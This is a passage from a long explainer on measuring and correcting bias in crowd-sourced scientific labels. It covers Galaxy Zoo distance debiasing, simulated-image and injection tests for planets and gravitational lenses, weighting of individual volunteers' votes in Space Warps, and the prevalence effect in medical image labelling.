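The two brackets cannot be separated using the votes. The correction treats the first one as zero, so it removes any real evolution of galaxies along with the bias. Bamford and colleagues acknowledged this. From studies of galaxy colours, they estimated that the ratio of red to blue galaxies might have changed by around 30% over the range of their data, though they considered the figure fairly uncertain. Removing evolution was convenient for them because they wanted to combine galaxies at different distances in a single study. However, the corrected votes cannot be used to test whether spirals were more common in the past, because the correction assumes that the proportion of spirals did not change.

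Even if galaxies did not evolve, the correction would give only the difference between the bias far away and the bias nearby, so any mistake that volunteers make equally at all distances remains in the labels. Blur also affects the nearest slice. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021), which describes a later round of the project with more sensitive images, compared votes on 33,124 galaxies that volunteers had also classified in Galaxy Zoo 2. Where the earlier votes had been divided, the share for "features" typically rose by 0.13. Inspecting the galaxies that changed most showed that volunteers were correctly recognising details that the older images had hidden. The nearest galaxies in an older survey are only the best-seen ones available, and better images might well change their labels too.

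When a galaxy received no votes for a feature, Hart and colleagues could not raise its vote fraction above zero, because they had no evidence for the feature and no way to distinguish one such galaxy from another. The number of galaxies with no votes for five or more arms rises quickly with distance. Even after the correction, the class with five or more arms shrank with distance, and some distant spirals are lost from the data.

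Matching by rank also assumes that distance lowers vote fractions without changing the order of the galaxies. This may be roughly true on average, but it will often be wrong for a particular galaxy. Suppose that two distant galaxies both have a raw fraction of 0.18, one because a few volunteers noticed real arms and the other because a few mistook noise for arms. The correction will give both 0.65. Hart and colleagues describe one galaxy whose most popular answer was four arms, with 27% of the vote, before correction and five or more arms, with 55%, afterward. The corrected answer may be right, but the correction provides little evidence about that particular galaxy.

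*Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* recommends debiased votes only for studying large populations. The paper used Hart and colleagues' method to debias its votes and found that the method over-corrected two questions, including the first, which asks whether a galaxy is smooth or has features. In the debiased votes, galaxies with features became more common with distance. The published fractions also have no error bars, although the uncertainty is substantial. The paper suggests that the right label for a galaxy will often lie between the raw and debiased fractions.

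Finally, the correction requires a redshift for every galaxy, and the luminosity and size that astronomers calculate from it. In Galaxy Zoo 2, 86% of the main sample had redshifts measured from the galaxies' spectra, and Willett and colleagues based their correction on those.

### Measuring the bias that remains

Cabrera-Vives, Miller and Schneider (2018), in *Systematic Labeling Bias in Galaxy Morphologies*, turned the same reasoning into a score that can be calculated for any set of labels. They sort galaxies into bins by their true properties, then split each bin into groups by something that affects only how well people can see them, such as a galaxy's apparent size compared with the blur of the image. They assume that the labels in the best-resolved group are right and measure how far the other groups depart from it:

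$$L = \sqrt{\text{average of } (f_{\text{group}} - f_{\text{best}})^2}$$

Here f is the share of galaxies in a group with a particular label, and the average covers all groups, bins and labels. If volunteers label 60% of the best-resolved galaxies in a bin as spirals, and 55%, 45% and 30% in groups with progressively worse images, L for that bin is about 0.17. If the labels did not depend on image quality, L would be close to zero.

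The researchers compared Galaxy Zoo with two catalogues labelled by experts and one made by a machine-learning program trained on expert labels. The smaller expert catalogue had 1,843 usable galaxies, too few to support any conclusion. In a comparison based on the larger one, with 13,916 galaxies, the experts were less biased than the volunteers but still biased. Expertise apparently helps, but even experts cannot see spiral arms that the atmosphere has blurred away.

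When they used redshift as the source of bias, as Bamford and colleagues had, the debiased Galaxy Zoo votes scored clearly better than the raw ones. When they used apparent size instead, the result depended on the share of the vote a label needed. At 50%, debiased labels were less biased than raw labels, but at 80% they were nearly as biased. The correction hardly changes near-unanimous votes because they are assumed to be right, but nearly everyone votes "elliptical" when an image is bad enough. One galaxy in the paper has clear spiral arms in a Hubble Space Telescope image, yet more than 95% of the volunteers who saw it in a ground-based image called it elliptical.

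Raising the threshold did not reduce the bias in the raw votes either. This is hard to reconcile with Lintott and colleagues' estimate that an 80% threshold removes most such misclassifications. The two results measure different things, but any estimate that relied on the vote-ratio correction would fall towards zero at high agreement even if the labels were wrong.

The machine-made catalogue had the lowest L, even though the program had learned from biased expert labels. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues attribute this to its inputs, which included colour and how concentrated a galaxy's light is. These are related to a galaxy's type and depend less on sharp images. However, the program would tend to misjudge red spirals and blue ellipticals. A low L also does not guarantee accuracy, since a program that called every galaxy elliptical would get a perfect score of zero because its labels would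 never vary with image quality.

### Distance bias in recent releases

Two large Galaxy Zoo catalogues from 2025 leave the distance bias in the votes. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, released labels for more than 41,000 galaxies from the Cosmic Dawn survey and explained why they had not debiased them. Most of the galaxies have redshifts between 0 and 1, and some are farther away. Light from redshift 1 set out nearly 8 billion years ago, much too long ago to assume galaxies have stayed the same. The software that estimates redshifts had also failed on about a fifth of the objects. The team published the raw votes with a warning that distant galaxies are more likely to appear featureless.

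Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, describe a catalogue of about 378,000 galaxies seen by the Euclid space telescope. A model trained on volunteers' answers predicts the share of people who would choose each answer. The columns they describe contain these predicted votes and their uncertainties, but no debiased version. *Galaxy Zoo DESI* (2023), the source of the earlier catalogue of 8.7 million galaxies, says that its predictions of how a galaxy looks are reliable, but that for fainter and more distant galaxies, appearance is an increasingly poor guide to how the galaxy would look up close. It leaves it to researchers to check that their conclusions do not depend on this difference. The same distinction applies to the Euclid catalogue.

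*Galaxy Spiral Arm Count vs. Concentration and Mass* (2026) applied this kind of correction for distance to Euclid galaxies out to redshift 1. It scales down the predicted votes for two arms so that the share of two-armed spirals stays constant with redshift, which increases the share with three arms. The paper reports large uncertainties. Many of the galaxies moved into the three-arm class may really have four or more arms, and the share with one arm rises with distance, which may be an artefact. The corrected three-arm share at redshift 1 is 30%, which agrees well with a separate James Webb Space Telescope result. Without that agreement there would be little reason to trust the figure, because assuming a constant two-arm share is much riskier over 8 billion years than over 1.5 billion.

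*Galaxy Zoo CEERS* (2025) covers an even longer period and applies its corrections more cautiously. It measures what fraction of disc galaxies have bars out to about redshift 4, where the light is some 12 billion years old. Votes for weak bars fall with distance, while votes for strong bars stay roughly constant, as one would expect if the fainter features were becoming too hard to see. The paper publishes the raw bar fractions beside the results of every combination of its corrections, so readers can see how much the result depends on them. It uses the smallest corrections for its final figures and treats those figures as lower limits.

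Other researchers have applied corrections from one sample to another. *BASS. XLIV. Morphological preferences of local hard X-ray selected AGN* (2025), a study of galaxies with active black holes at their centres, weighted its counts by redshift using the ratio of debiased to raw fractions from *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*. The borrowed trends include those for smooth and featured galaxies, which *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* had found to be over-corrected, so the new counts may well contain the same error. *Overlap Zoo Beta* (2026), a catalogue of about 800 pairs of overlapping galaxies, compared its labels with the same debiased votes but repeated the warning about over-correction.

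Debiased votes are also missing for some kinds of answer. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) used the original Galaxy Zoo votes in its experiments because debiased votes did not exist for all six classes. A neural network trained on uncorrected votes can learn the distance bias.

### The general recipe

The method does not depend on anything peculiar to galaxies. It has four steps:

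1. Choose a nuisance variable, a property that affects the label but should not, such as distance.
2. Group items whose true properties are similar, such as galaxies of the same luminosity and size.
3. Assume that the true mix of labels within each group does not change with the nuisance variable.
4. Adjust the labels of badly seen items until their distribution matches that of the best-seen items in the same group.

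Willett and colleagues describe a similar correction for the apparent gap between two galaxies. Volunteers are more likely to report a merger when two galaxies appear close together, even if one is far behind the other and they cannot be merging. Casteels and colleagues (2013) took pairs with very different redshifts, which line up only by chance, and calculated their average merger vote at each apparent separation. They then subtracted this from the average for pairs that really are close together in space. This method relies on a safer assumption than the distance correction does, because the true merger rate among chance pairs is zero, not just constant. Like the distance correction, it works for averages but is hard to apply to individual galaxies.

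The third step is usually the hardest to defend. It fails if the nuisance variable is related to the truth even within groups, as distance is when galaxies evolve. The same problem arises when researchers correct AI preference labels for answer length, since a longer answer may actually be better. A large sample cannot settle the question, because the votes look the same whether the truth changed or only the view did. For that reason, *Galaxy Zoo: Hubble*, which looked much farther back in time, showed volunteers images altered to make galaxies look more distant instead of assuming a constant population.

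## Simulated images: measuring what volunteers miss

Galaxy Zoo: Hubble, the third phase of Galaxy Zoo, collected votes on 119,849 galaxies in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Light from a typical galaxy in the sample left it more than seven billion years ago. The team could not assume that the mix of galaxy types had stayed the same since then, so it used altered images to measure how distance affected the votes.

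### Making nearby galaxies look distant

*Galaxy Zoo: Hubble* began with Sloan images of 288 nearby galaxies, including spirals, ellipticals, mergers and edge-on discs. The FERENGI program reduced the brightness and detail of each image to match what Hubble would record if the galaxy were at a redshift between 0.3 and 1. Galaxies also tend to be brighter at high redshift, by an amount astronomers know only roughly, so the team made versions with up to eight different rates of brightening. Volunteers classified the resulting 6,624 images on the ordinary website.

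A galaxy's true type is the same in every version of its picture, so any change in the votes must come from the change in the picture. One galaxy received 90% of the vote for "features" in its nearest version and 22.5% in its farthest. Another galaxy's share fell from 100% to 37.5%. Astronomers would have taken both for ellipticals based on the votes for the farthest versions.

To turn these falls into a correction, the team assumed that the share of people who do not report features grows exponentially with redshift. If f<sub>0.3</sub> is the vote fraction for "features" at redshift 0.3, the vote fraction at a higher redshift z is

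$$f_z = 1 - (1 - f_{0.3})\, e^{(z-0.3)/\zeta}$$

A larger ζ means that votes fall more slowly. Working backwards gives the debiased vote fraction, with redshift 0.3 as the standard of good viewing:

$$f_{\text{debiased}} = 1 - (1 - f_{\text{raw}})\, e^{-(z-0.3)/\zeta}$$

The team estimated ζ from the simulated images and found that it depended only weakly on a galaxy's surface brightness μ (its brightness per unit area of sky), with log<sub>10</sub> ζ = 0.50 − 0.03μ. For a galaxy with μ = 20, ζ is about 0.79. At redshift 1, the correction then raises a raw vote fraction of 0.35 to about 0.73.

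The formula is unreliable when few volunteers vote for features. It would give the same galaxy a debiased vote fraction of 0.59 even if nobody had reported features, which would be absurd for a true elliptical. The team therefore had to work out which galaxies it could correct.

The researchers grouped the simulated images by redshift and surface brightness, then plotted each galaxy's vote fraction at the simulated distance against its vote fraction at redshift 0.3. Where the curve was steep, each vote fraction at the simulated distance corresponded to a single value at redshift 0.3, so the correction could work. Where the curve was nearly flat (a slope below 0.4), a low vote fraction could belong to either an elliptical or a disc whose features were no longer visible. About half of the simulated images were in these flat regions.

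The real galaxies in the main sample divided as follows:

| Status | Galaxies |
|---|---|
| Redshift 0.3 or less, no correction needed | 13,815 |
| Correctable | 29,527 |
| Curve too flat to correct | 9,667 |
| Too few comparable simulated images | 53,555 |
| No redshift available | 7,141 |

The team could correct only about 30% of the galaxies that were beyond redshift 0.3 or had no known redshift. The paper's text gives 17%, which does not match its table of counts. For the 9,667 galaxies in the flat regions, the team published a range of plausible values and treated the raw vote fraction as a lower limit. This is more cautious than the earlier corrections, which gave single debiased values.

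The method also needs many votes. An average of just four people per simulated image answered the later questions in the tree, such as those about spiral arms, so the team corrected only the first question.

There was little independent evidence to check the results against. Only nine galaxies whose vote fractions had risen from below 0.25 to above 0.5 also appeared in a catalogue labelled by experts. The experts had seen some sign of a disc in seven of them, which is encouraging, but nine galaxies are far too few to settle the matter. The estimate of ζ is also less secure than it might seem from the number of images, because only 28 of the original galaxies had enough usable versions to contribute to it.

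Simulation avoids assuming a constant population, but it assumes instead that distant galaxies look like nearby galaxies seen from farther away. This is reasonable for a distant spiral, but many galaxies in the early universe were irregular and clumpy, with few close counterparts nearby, so the 288 originals may be a poor guide to how volunteers see them.

Researchers can add nuisance variables other than distance to a picture. The Hubble team put bright points of light into the centres of galaxies, in three colours and five brightnesses, because the glow around a feeding black hole can look like a central bulge of stars. Volunteers did not know which pictures had been altered until they had classified them. The team also removed most of the colour from pictures of 3,927 galaxies, and swapped red and blue in another set, to test whether colour influenced the votes.

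### Hiding planets in real data

When volunteers search for rare objects, the main worry is how many they miss. An injection test adds simulated objects to real data and counts how many the volunteers find. It measures completeness, the share of real objects that a search finds.

Planet Hunters used this method in a search for planets around other stars. Its volunteers looked at data from NASA's Kepler telescope, which recorded the brightness of more than 150,000 stars about every half hour. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it. A planet the size of Earth dims a star like the Sun by only 0.0084%. The dip is proportional to the area of the planet's disc, so it is four times as deep for a planet with twice Earth's radius and 16 times as deep for one with four times Earth's radius.

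In *Planet Hunters*, Schwamb, Lintott and colleagues (2012) took real graphs of stars' brightness and subtracted the light that a simulated planet would have blocked. This kept the stars' natural flickering and the instrument's faults, which a wholly artificial graph might have lacked. They made 6,494 such graphs, with planets of 2 to 15 Earth radii on orbits lasting half a day to 15 days. Volunteers did not learn that a planet was simulated until they had submitted their answer.

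The project detected at least 85% of the simulated planets that were four or more times Earth's radius, but its detection rate dropped rapidly for smaller ones. Volunteers had also recovered most of the large planets already on the Kepler team's list. If Kepler's software had missed many others of that size, the volunteers should have found them, so Schwamb and colleagues concluded that the list of large planets on short orbits was nearly complete.

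The test conditions differed slightly from those of the search. Volunteers saw most of the simulated planets after they had finished most of the real data, on an updated website and alongside graphs from a later period. The researchers expected this to make little difference, but the Galaxy Zoo team had found that voting behaviour could change from month to month. The simulated planets also crossed the middle of their stars, which makes the dips as long as possible and perhaps a little easier to notice.

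An injection test can turn a count of discoveries into an estimate of how many objects exist:

$$\text{number that exist} \approx \frac{\text{number reported} \times \text{purity}}{\text{completeness}}$$

Purity is the share of reported objects that are real. Suppose that every report is correct, and that volunteers find 85% of large planets but only 40% of small ones:

| Size | Reported | Completeness | Estimated total |
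|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 34 | 85% | 40 |
| Small | 20 | 40% | 50 |

Large planets look more common in the reports, but small ones are actually more common. The correction has to be made separately for each size, because a single average completeness would leave large planets in the lead. (These are only the planets that pass in front of their stars as seen from Earth. Most do not, and astronomers correct for that separately.)

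The estimate for small planets is also more sensitive to error. If their completeness were 30% instead of 40%, their estimated total would rise from 50 to 67, while the same ten-point drop for large planets would raise theirs only from 40 to about 45. If five of the 20 reported small planets were false detections, the estimated total would fall to about 38, and large planets would appear more common. An injection test does not measure purity, so researchers need separate evidence for that.

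### Easy and hard gravitational lenses

A gravitational lens is a galaxy, or group of galaxies, whose gravity bends the light of a galaxy behind it into arcs, rings or several images. Fewer than one galaxy in a thousand is a strong lens. In the Space Warps project, volunteers look for lenses in survey images. The scientists add simulated lenses to train the volunteers, keep them alert and measure their performance.

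*Survey of gravitationally lensed objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (Sonnenfeld, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes a search of about 288,000 galaxies in Hyper Suprime-Cam images. Around 6,000 volunteers took part in 2018. The researchers made some 12,000 simulated lenses by adding distorted images of background galaxies to real pictures. They classed about 60% as easy and the rest as hard, using rules based on the size and brightness of the distorted images. For example, a lens was hard if its arcs outshone the foreground galaxy in fewer than 40 pixels.

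They combined the volunteers' answers into a probability that each picture contained a lens, giving more weight to people who did well on the training images. A lens passed if this probability was above 50%. Only about a third of the hard lenses passed, compared with 90% of the easy ones. The distorted images were invisible in many of the hard pictures, so even perfect observers would have missed some of them.

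Those two figures do not give the completeness of the search, because that depends on how many real lenses are easy:

| Share of lenses that are easy | Overall completeness |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 45% |

The simulated lenses correspond to the middle row, but the researchers chose them to show volunteers as many kinds of lens as possible, not to match the mix in the sky. They deliberately included a smaller proportion of very lopsided lenses than occurs in nature. In these lenses, one image is bright and the other almost invisible. Roughly half of the search's "possible" lenses were lopsided like this or showed only a single arc. If even a fraction of them are real, such lenses could outnumber all the others.

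In principle, the researchers could avoid the problem by measuring completeness separately for each kind of lens, as in the planet example. They tried this using the brightness of the distorted images compared with the background noise, and the size of the ring or arc. But easy and hard lenses that matched on both measures still had very different chances of being found, so other properties clearly mattered, including the contrast with the foreground galaxy and the arrangement of the images. Sonnenfeld and colleagues therefore thought overall completeness would be difficult to estimate without a realistic simulation of the whole population.

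### Random samples in the Euclid search

In November 2026, the Euclid team published a much larger search. Five neural networks scored 68 million objects, volunteers inspected the most promising ones in two stages, and specialists gave the final grades. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,073 definite lenses and 8,999 probable ones, most of them new. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains how the search worked and estimates how many lenses it missed.

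The team put simulated lenses through both volunteer stages and the expert grading. Lenses with bright arcs were much more likely to pass. When the signal was less than about ten times the noise, the chance of passing all three stages was typically below 20%. Larger rings and arcs were easier to find, but size did not make up for faintness.

These results cover only the human part of the search, so they cannot give the completeness of the whole search. The team did not run the simulated lenses through the neural networks, which respond differently to simulated and real lenses. The networks' highest-scoring objects also went directly to the experts, who found about four in five of the definite lenses in the main search this way.

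The published completeness figures come from random samples of real objects. The team checked the networks by showing volunteers 50,000 random objects, regardless of the networks' scores. It checked the volunteers by showing experts about 1,000 random objects from the first volunteer stage and 2,000 from the second. The team used these audits to estimate how many lenses each stage had missed, scaling up the number found in a sample of the objects that stage had rejected.

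In one band of scores at the second volunteer stage, for example, the sample contained 781 objects that volunteers had rejected, and experts graded 47 of them as definite lenses. Volunteers had rejected 14,315 objects in that band altogether, so they had probably missed about 860 definite lenses (14,315 × 47/781).

The estimate for the neural networks is much less certain. They rejected about 60 million objects, of which 49,876 were in the random sample, so each of these represents about 1,200 rejected objects. Only one of the 49,876 was a probable lens, and none was a definite one. Volunteers had inspected the sample first, and at this stage they pass on only about a quarter of definite and probable lenses. The one probable lens therefore suggests that the networks missed about 1,200/0.24, or 5,000, lenses, with a plausible range from a few hundred to more than 20,000.

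Putting the stages together gives these estimates:

| | Definite | Definite and probable |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the main search | 4,980 | 10,600 |
| Missed by neural networks | 490 | 5,300 |
| Missed at first volunteer stage | 270 | 7,100 |
| Missed at second volunteer stage | 860 | 7,000 |
| Published completeness | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Dividing the number found by the total gives about 0.75 and 0.35. The published values are slightly lower, probably because the number of missed lenses could be much higher than the central estimate but not much lower. The uncertainty range for definite lenses is 0.58 to 0.81.

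Some of the misses resulted from limited expert time rather than errors of perception. The experts could inspect only 0.04% of the objects, so the team set a very high threshold for passing objects to them, and many that the volunteers had ranked highly fell short. A lower threshold would have found more lenses but given the experts more work than they could manage.

The completeness figures of 0.73 and 0.34 apply to the main search, which covered about 1,750 square degrees. The team had already searched another 250 square degrees to train and test the networks, and found a disproportionately large share of the definite lenses there. For the whole area, Lines and colleagues give 0.81 and 0.43. In the body of their paper, Holloway and colleagues attribute slightly different figures, 78% and 42%, to the companion paper. These may be left over from an earlier draft, since their conclusions give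 0.81 for definite lenses.

Random samples have an important advantage over simulations because they contain real objects in their natural proportions, including kinds nobody thought to simulate. But someone has to recognise the lenses in them. The Euclid calculation treats the experts' grades as the truth, so it leaves out any lens that they would also miss. The experts disagreed about many objects, and the team adjusted their grades for how generous each expert was. Some objects graded as definite lenses may not be lenses either. Later measurements of one suggested that its "arc" was at the same distance as the supposed lens, and so was probably part of it.

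Simulated lenses can reveal mistakes that volunteers and experts share, because the researchers know where they placed each one. They complement random samples, which are very inefficient for studying rare objects. The random sample of 50,000 Euclid images contained only five definite lenses.

### Objects that nobody thought to simulate

The main weakness of an injection test is that it measures performance only on the kinds of object researchers insert. The first Space Warps search shows how much this can matter. Some 37,000 volunteers searched 430,000 overlapping pictures from a survey by a telescope in Hawaii (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015, *Space Warps*). Based on the volunteers' performance on the training images, the researchers expected the final sample to contain more than 90% of the lenses.

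But they had removed simulated lenses that were likely to be hard to spot, including those whose second-brightest image was too faint. This was sensible for training, since beginners learn little from a lens they cannot see, but it meant that the 90% applied only to lenses like those left in the test. Marshall and colleagues acknowledged that volunteers should not necessarily be expected to find lenses that the same criteria would have excluded. In the Hyper Suprime-Cam search, which kept the hard lenses, the pass rate was 90% for easy lenses but only about 67% for all simulated lenses.

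Volunteers can sometimes find a kind of object that the simulations leave out. Most of the simulated lenses had blue or green arcs, because most of the background galaxies that lenses magnify are blue from forming new stars. But Marshall and colleagues cite another search in which volunteers trained mainly on blue and green arcs discovered a red one. They saw this as evidence that people can imagine lenses unlike the examples they have been shown.

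The Hyper Suprime-Cam search is a counterexample. Its training lenses were also almost all blue, and the volunteers' combined answers missed a probable lens with a red background galaxy. The lens entered the catalogue only because one volunteer pointed it out on the project's forum. Sonnenfeld and colleagues suggested that the training might have left volunteers unprepared for it, though one of its images was also barely visible. From one success and one failure, we can tell that volunteers sometimes recognise unfamiliar lenses, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would need to add a few hundred red lenses to the pictures without first training volunteers on them.

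Euclid's simulations also have gaps, since they were not designed to represent lenses in which the foreground object is a spiral, a merger or a group of galaxies. Lines and colleagues think the measured recovery rates are probably too high for these lenses, because volunteers and experts are less familiar with them and spiral arms can hide or imitate an arc. The search still found 1,060 candidate lenses among disc galaxies seen at a steep angle, but without a suitable simulation it is hard to know what share of the total this represents.

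Researchers can check a search for gaps by seeing whether it recovers objects that other people have already found. Previous searches had reported 549 lenses in the area that Euclid covered, and the new search recovered 78% of them. It recovered 96% of those that looked certain in Euclid's images, missing 13 of 303. Volunteers were responsible for eight of these misses. Four of the eight lenses had unusually diffuse arcs, and the other four had no obvious second image. These features suggest what to simulate next.

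The 96% is still probably too high for lenses in general. Most of the known lenses were found with ground-based telescopes, which can find only bright, widely separated examples, so this test also leaves out the lenses that are hardest to see. Testing human reviewers by planting errors in AI outputs has the same limitation, because a high score shows only that reviewers can catch the kinds of errors that were planted.

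## Known-answer items and expert samples: measuring each classifier

Scientists can use simulated lenses to test each volunteer as well as the search as a whole. They can mix known-answer items, whose correct labels they already have, into the ordinary work and use each volunteer's results to decide how much that person's other votes should count. This corrects well for careless or inexperienced volunteers, but it does little about mistakes that capable volunteers share unless the known-answer items include the kind of image that causes them.

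### How Space Warps weighs a vote

For the first Space Warps search, Marshall and colleagues wrote a program called SWAP (the Space Warps Analysis Pipeline), which keeps a confusion matrix for every volunteer, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true class. Here the table has only two independent numbers: the share of simulated lenses that the volunteer marks, and the share of known non-lenses that the volunteer leaves unmarked. Both begin at 50%, so a newcomer's vote has no effect, and SWAP updates them as the volunteer sees more training images. Training images made up about 40% of the first images each person saw, and eventually 10%.

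Each picture starts with a probability of 2 in 10,000 of containing a lens, since the team expected roughly 100 lenses in 430,000 pictures. SWAP then applies Bayes' theorem after every vote. The rule is simplest in terms of odds (the probability that there is a lens divided by the probability that there is not):

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{vote} \mid \text{lens})}{P(\text{vote} \mid \text{no lens})}$$

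Suppose that every volunteer says "lens" for 90% of lenses and for 10% of non-lenses. A vote for "lens" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a vote against divides them by 9. If everyone who sees a picture says "lens", its probability rises as follows:

| Votes for "lens" | Probability of a lens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 6 | 99% |

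The project counted a picture as a detection once its probability passed 95%, which takes six agreeing votes. It withdrew a picture once its probability fell below 1 in 10 million, which takes four votes against. In practice, pictures typically needed about ten votes to reach either threshold, partly because many volunteers had seen too few training images for their votes to carry much weight.

With individual matrices, the search recovered about 90% of the simulated lenses in both stages. When the team reran the analysis with every volunteer's two numbers fixed at 75%, so that all votes counted equally, recovery never reached 80% in the first stage or 60% in the second. Even a volunteer who was wrong every time would be useful, because SWAP would come to treat each of that person's votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

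### A faint lens that everyone misses

SWAP assumes that a volunteer is equally likely to recognise any lens, regardless of its type or faintness. Suppose that the volunteers in the example, who spot 90% of the training lenses, spot one faint type only 30% of the time. Of ten votes on such a lens, about three will be for "lens" and seven against. SWAP still uses the 90% and 10% figures, so it multiplies the odds by 9 three times and divides them by 9 seven times. The probability falls to about 3 in 100 million, and further votes would lower it more, so the project withdraws the picture.

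Those ten votes are actually mild evidence that there is a lens. For the faint type, a "lens" vote is three times as likely when there is a lens as when there is not (30% against 10%), and a vote against is only slightly less likely (70% against 90%). The odds should therefore change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^3 \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^7 \approx 4.6$$

They should rise nearly fivefold, but SWAP cuts them by a factor of more than 6,000. If voting on a picture stops when it reaches either threshold, an ordinary lens in this example will almost always pass, and a faint one will pass about six times in 1,000. The problem would not show up in the volunteers' records, because the volunteers do find 90% of the lenses used to test them.

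Marshall and colleagues suggested letting the matrices vary with a lens's colour, brightness and image separation. This would correct SWAP's interpretation of the votes, but it requires known-answer items of the difficult type, most of which the first search had deliberately left out. It would also require many more votes. Even with the correct figures for the faint type, raising a picture's probability of containing a lens from 2 in 10,000 to 95% would take about 75 votes on average.

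The 2026 Euclid search used the same formula with a starting probability of 5 in 10,000. Holloway and colleagues treat the results as scores for ranking objects rather than as true probabilities, because the volunteers' records came from simulated lenses, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such objects are lenses.

### Inferring skill from agreement

Many projects have no known answers to test people with, so they estimate skill from how people's answers agree with one another. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. The usual procedure starts by treating the majority answer to each item as correct. It then calculates a confusion matrix for each person, uses the matrices to re-estimate the answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

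This method can work well when people make unrelated mistakes. If several people agree and one disagrees, the one who disagrees is probably wrong. But the method's key assumption, set out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that once the true label is fixed, one person's answer gives no information about another's. A shared bias breaks that assumption. If blur makes most people label a distant spiral galaxy as elliptical, the model will treat their agreement as strong evidence that it is elliptical.

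The model also needs an outside assumption about how accurate people are. In the two-answer version described in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014), researchers typically assume that people are right at least half the time, either individually or on average. Without that assumption, researchers could not tell from the votes whether the crowd was right 70% of the time, or right 30% of the time with all the true labels reversed. As with the jury theorem, the assumption can hold overall but fail for distant spirals, which the model does not treat separately.

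Galaxy Zoo used a simpler method. Lintott and colleagues set each volunteer's weight to the average vote share of the answers that person had chosen, recalculated the vote shares using the weights, and repeated the process. If 85% of people call a distant spiral elliptical, a volunteer who agrees with them scores 0.85 for that galaxy, and one who notices the faint arms scores 0.15. Over many such galaxies, the more observant volunteer loses influence and the shared error grows. Land and colleagues warned that the method might penalise people who were more careful than average.

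Later rounds of the project used agreement more sparingly. Willett and colleagues reduced the weight of volunteers who disagreed with others unusually often, but gave no extra weight to those who agreed most. In *Galaxy Zoo: Hubble*, 95% of volunteers kept their full weight and the bottom 1% had almost none. The weighting barely changed the overall results, but it filtered out people who were clicking at random or trying to cause trouble. Agreement is a reasonable way to detect such people, because random clicking looks very different from an honest mistake that thousands of people make.

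### When the target is rare

Known-answer items can also change how people answer. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined whether crowds correct this effect and, if not, what does.

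They first reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students knew what share of the cells in each block was cancerous. When the share was 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of three, five and seven people missed progressively more. When the share was 90%, false alarms likewise became more common as the crowd grew. In a milder version, with shares of 25% and 75%, larger crowds made fewer errors of both kinds.

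The jury theorem predicts this reversal, since the average person was wrong about more than half of the rare cells, but it predicts only a small loss. If every judgement had the same 51.1% chance of being a miss, a majority of seven would miss about 52.4%. In this case, the main drawback of paying six more people would have been the wasted money rather than the extra errors.

Some of the students' caution was also reasonable. If only one cell in ten is cancerous, a doubtful cell probably isn't, and someone trying to minimize mistakes should label it non-cancerous. The trouble comes partly from combining the votes, because each person has already allowed for the rarity of cancer, so a majority vote of seven people counts it seven times. SWAP avoids this in principle by including the rarity of lenses once, in the starting probability, and using each vote only for the evidence it adds.

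Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were known-answer items, which gave immediate feedback and determined the prizes. The rest gave no feedback, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. The researchers formed four groups by varying the share of known-answer items that showed cancerous cells (20% or 50%) and how people answered (yes or no, or a probability on a slider).

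Raising the share to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, even though the images being labelled were the same. With four non-cancerous cells for every cancerous one, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds as many errors as a four-point fall in the miss rate removes. The trade is worthwhile if missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm, as it usually is in medicine.

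The probabilities made a further correction possible. If p is the original probability, the recalibrated probability f satisfies

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

A positive β raises every probability, and an α above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, the odds triple, so a probability of 30% becomes 56% and the label changes from "not cancerous" to "cancerous". The researchers chose the values of α and β that best fitted the true labels of the feedback items, then applied them to the other images.

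They recalibrated each person's answers first. They then averaged nine people's answers for each image and, in one version, recalibrated the average as well. These are the results when 20% of the feedback items were cancerous:

| Label | Cancerous cells missed |
|---|---|
| One person, yes or no or a probability | 35–40% |
| Majority of nine yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Average of nine individually recalibrated probabilities | about 55% |
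| The same average, recalibrated again | about 9% |

Correcting individuals alone made the labels much worse because averaging people's estimates does not combine the evidence behind them. Suppose that 20% of cells are cancerous and that nine well-calibrated people each give a cell a 30% chance. Each has seen something that raises the probability above 20%. If they had all noticed different things, their combined evidence would put the chance at about 97%, but the average is still 30%. People notice many of the same things, so the right answer lies between 30% and 97%. In one example from the experiment, about three-quarters of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The second recalibration used the feedback items to correct this underestimate, while false alarms stayed at about 3%.

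The researchers also trained neural networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images against the true labels. The networks largely reproduced the pattern of errors in their training labels. Those trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels themselves. When 20% of the feedback items were cancerous, the networks trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest. However, all the networks' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels, so the networks still needed checking even when the labels were better.

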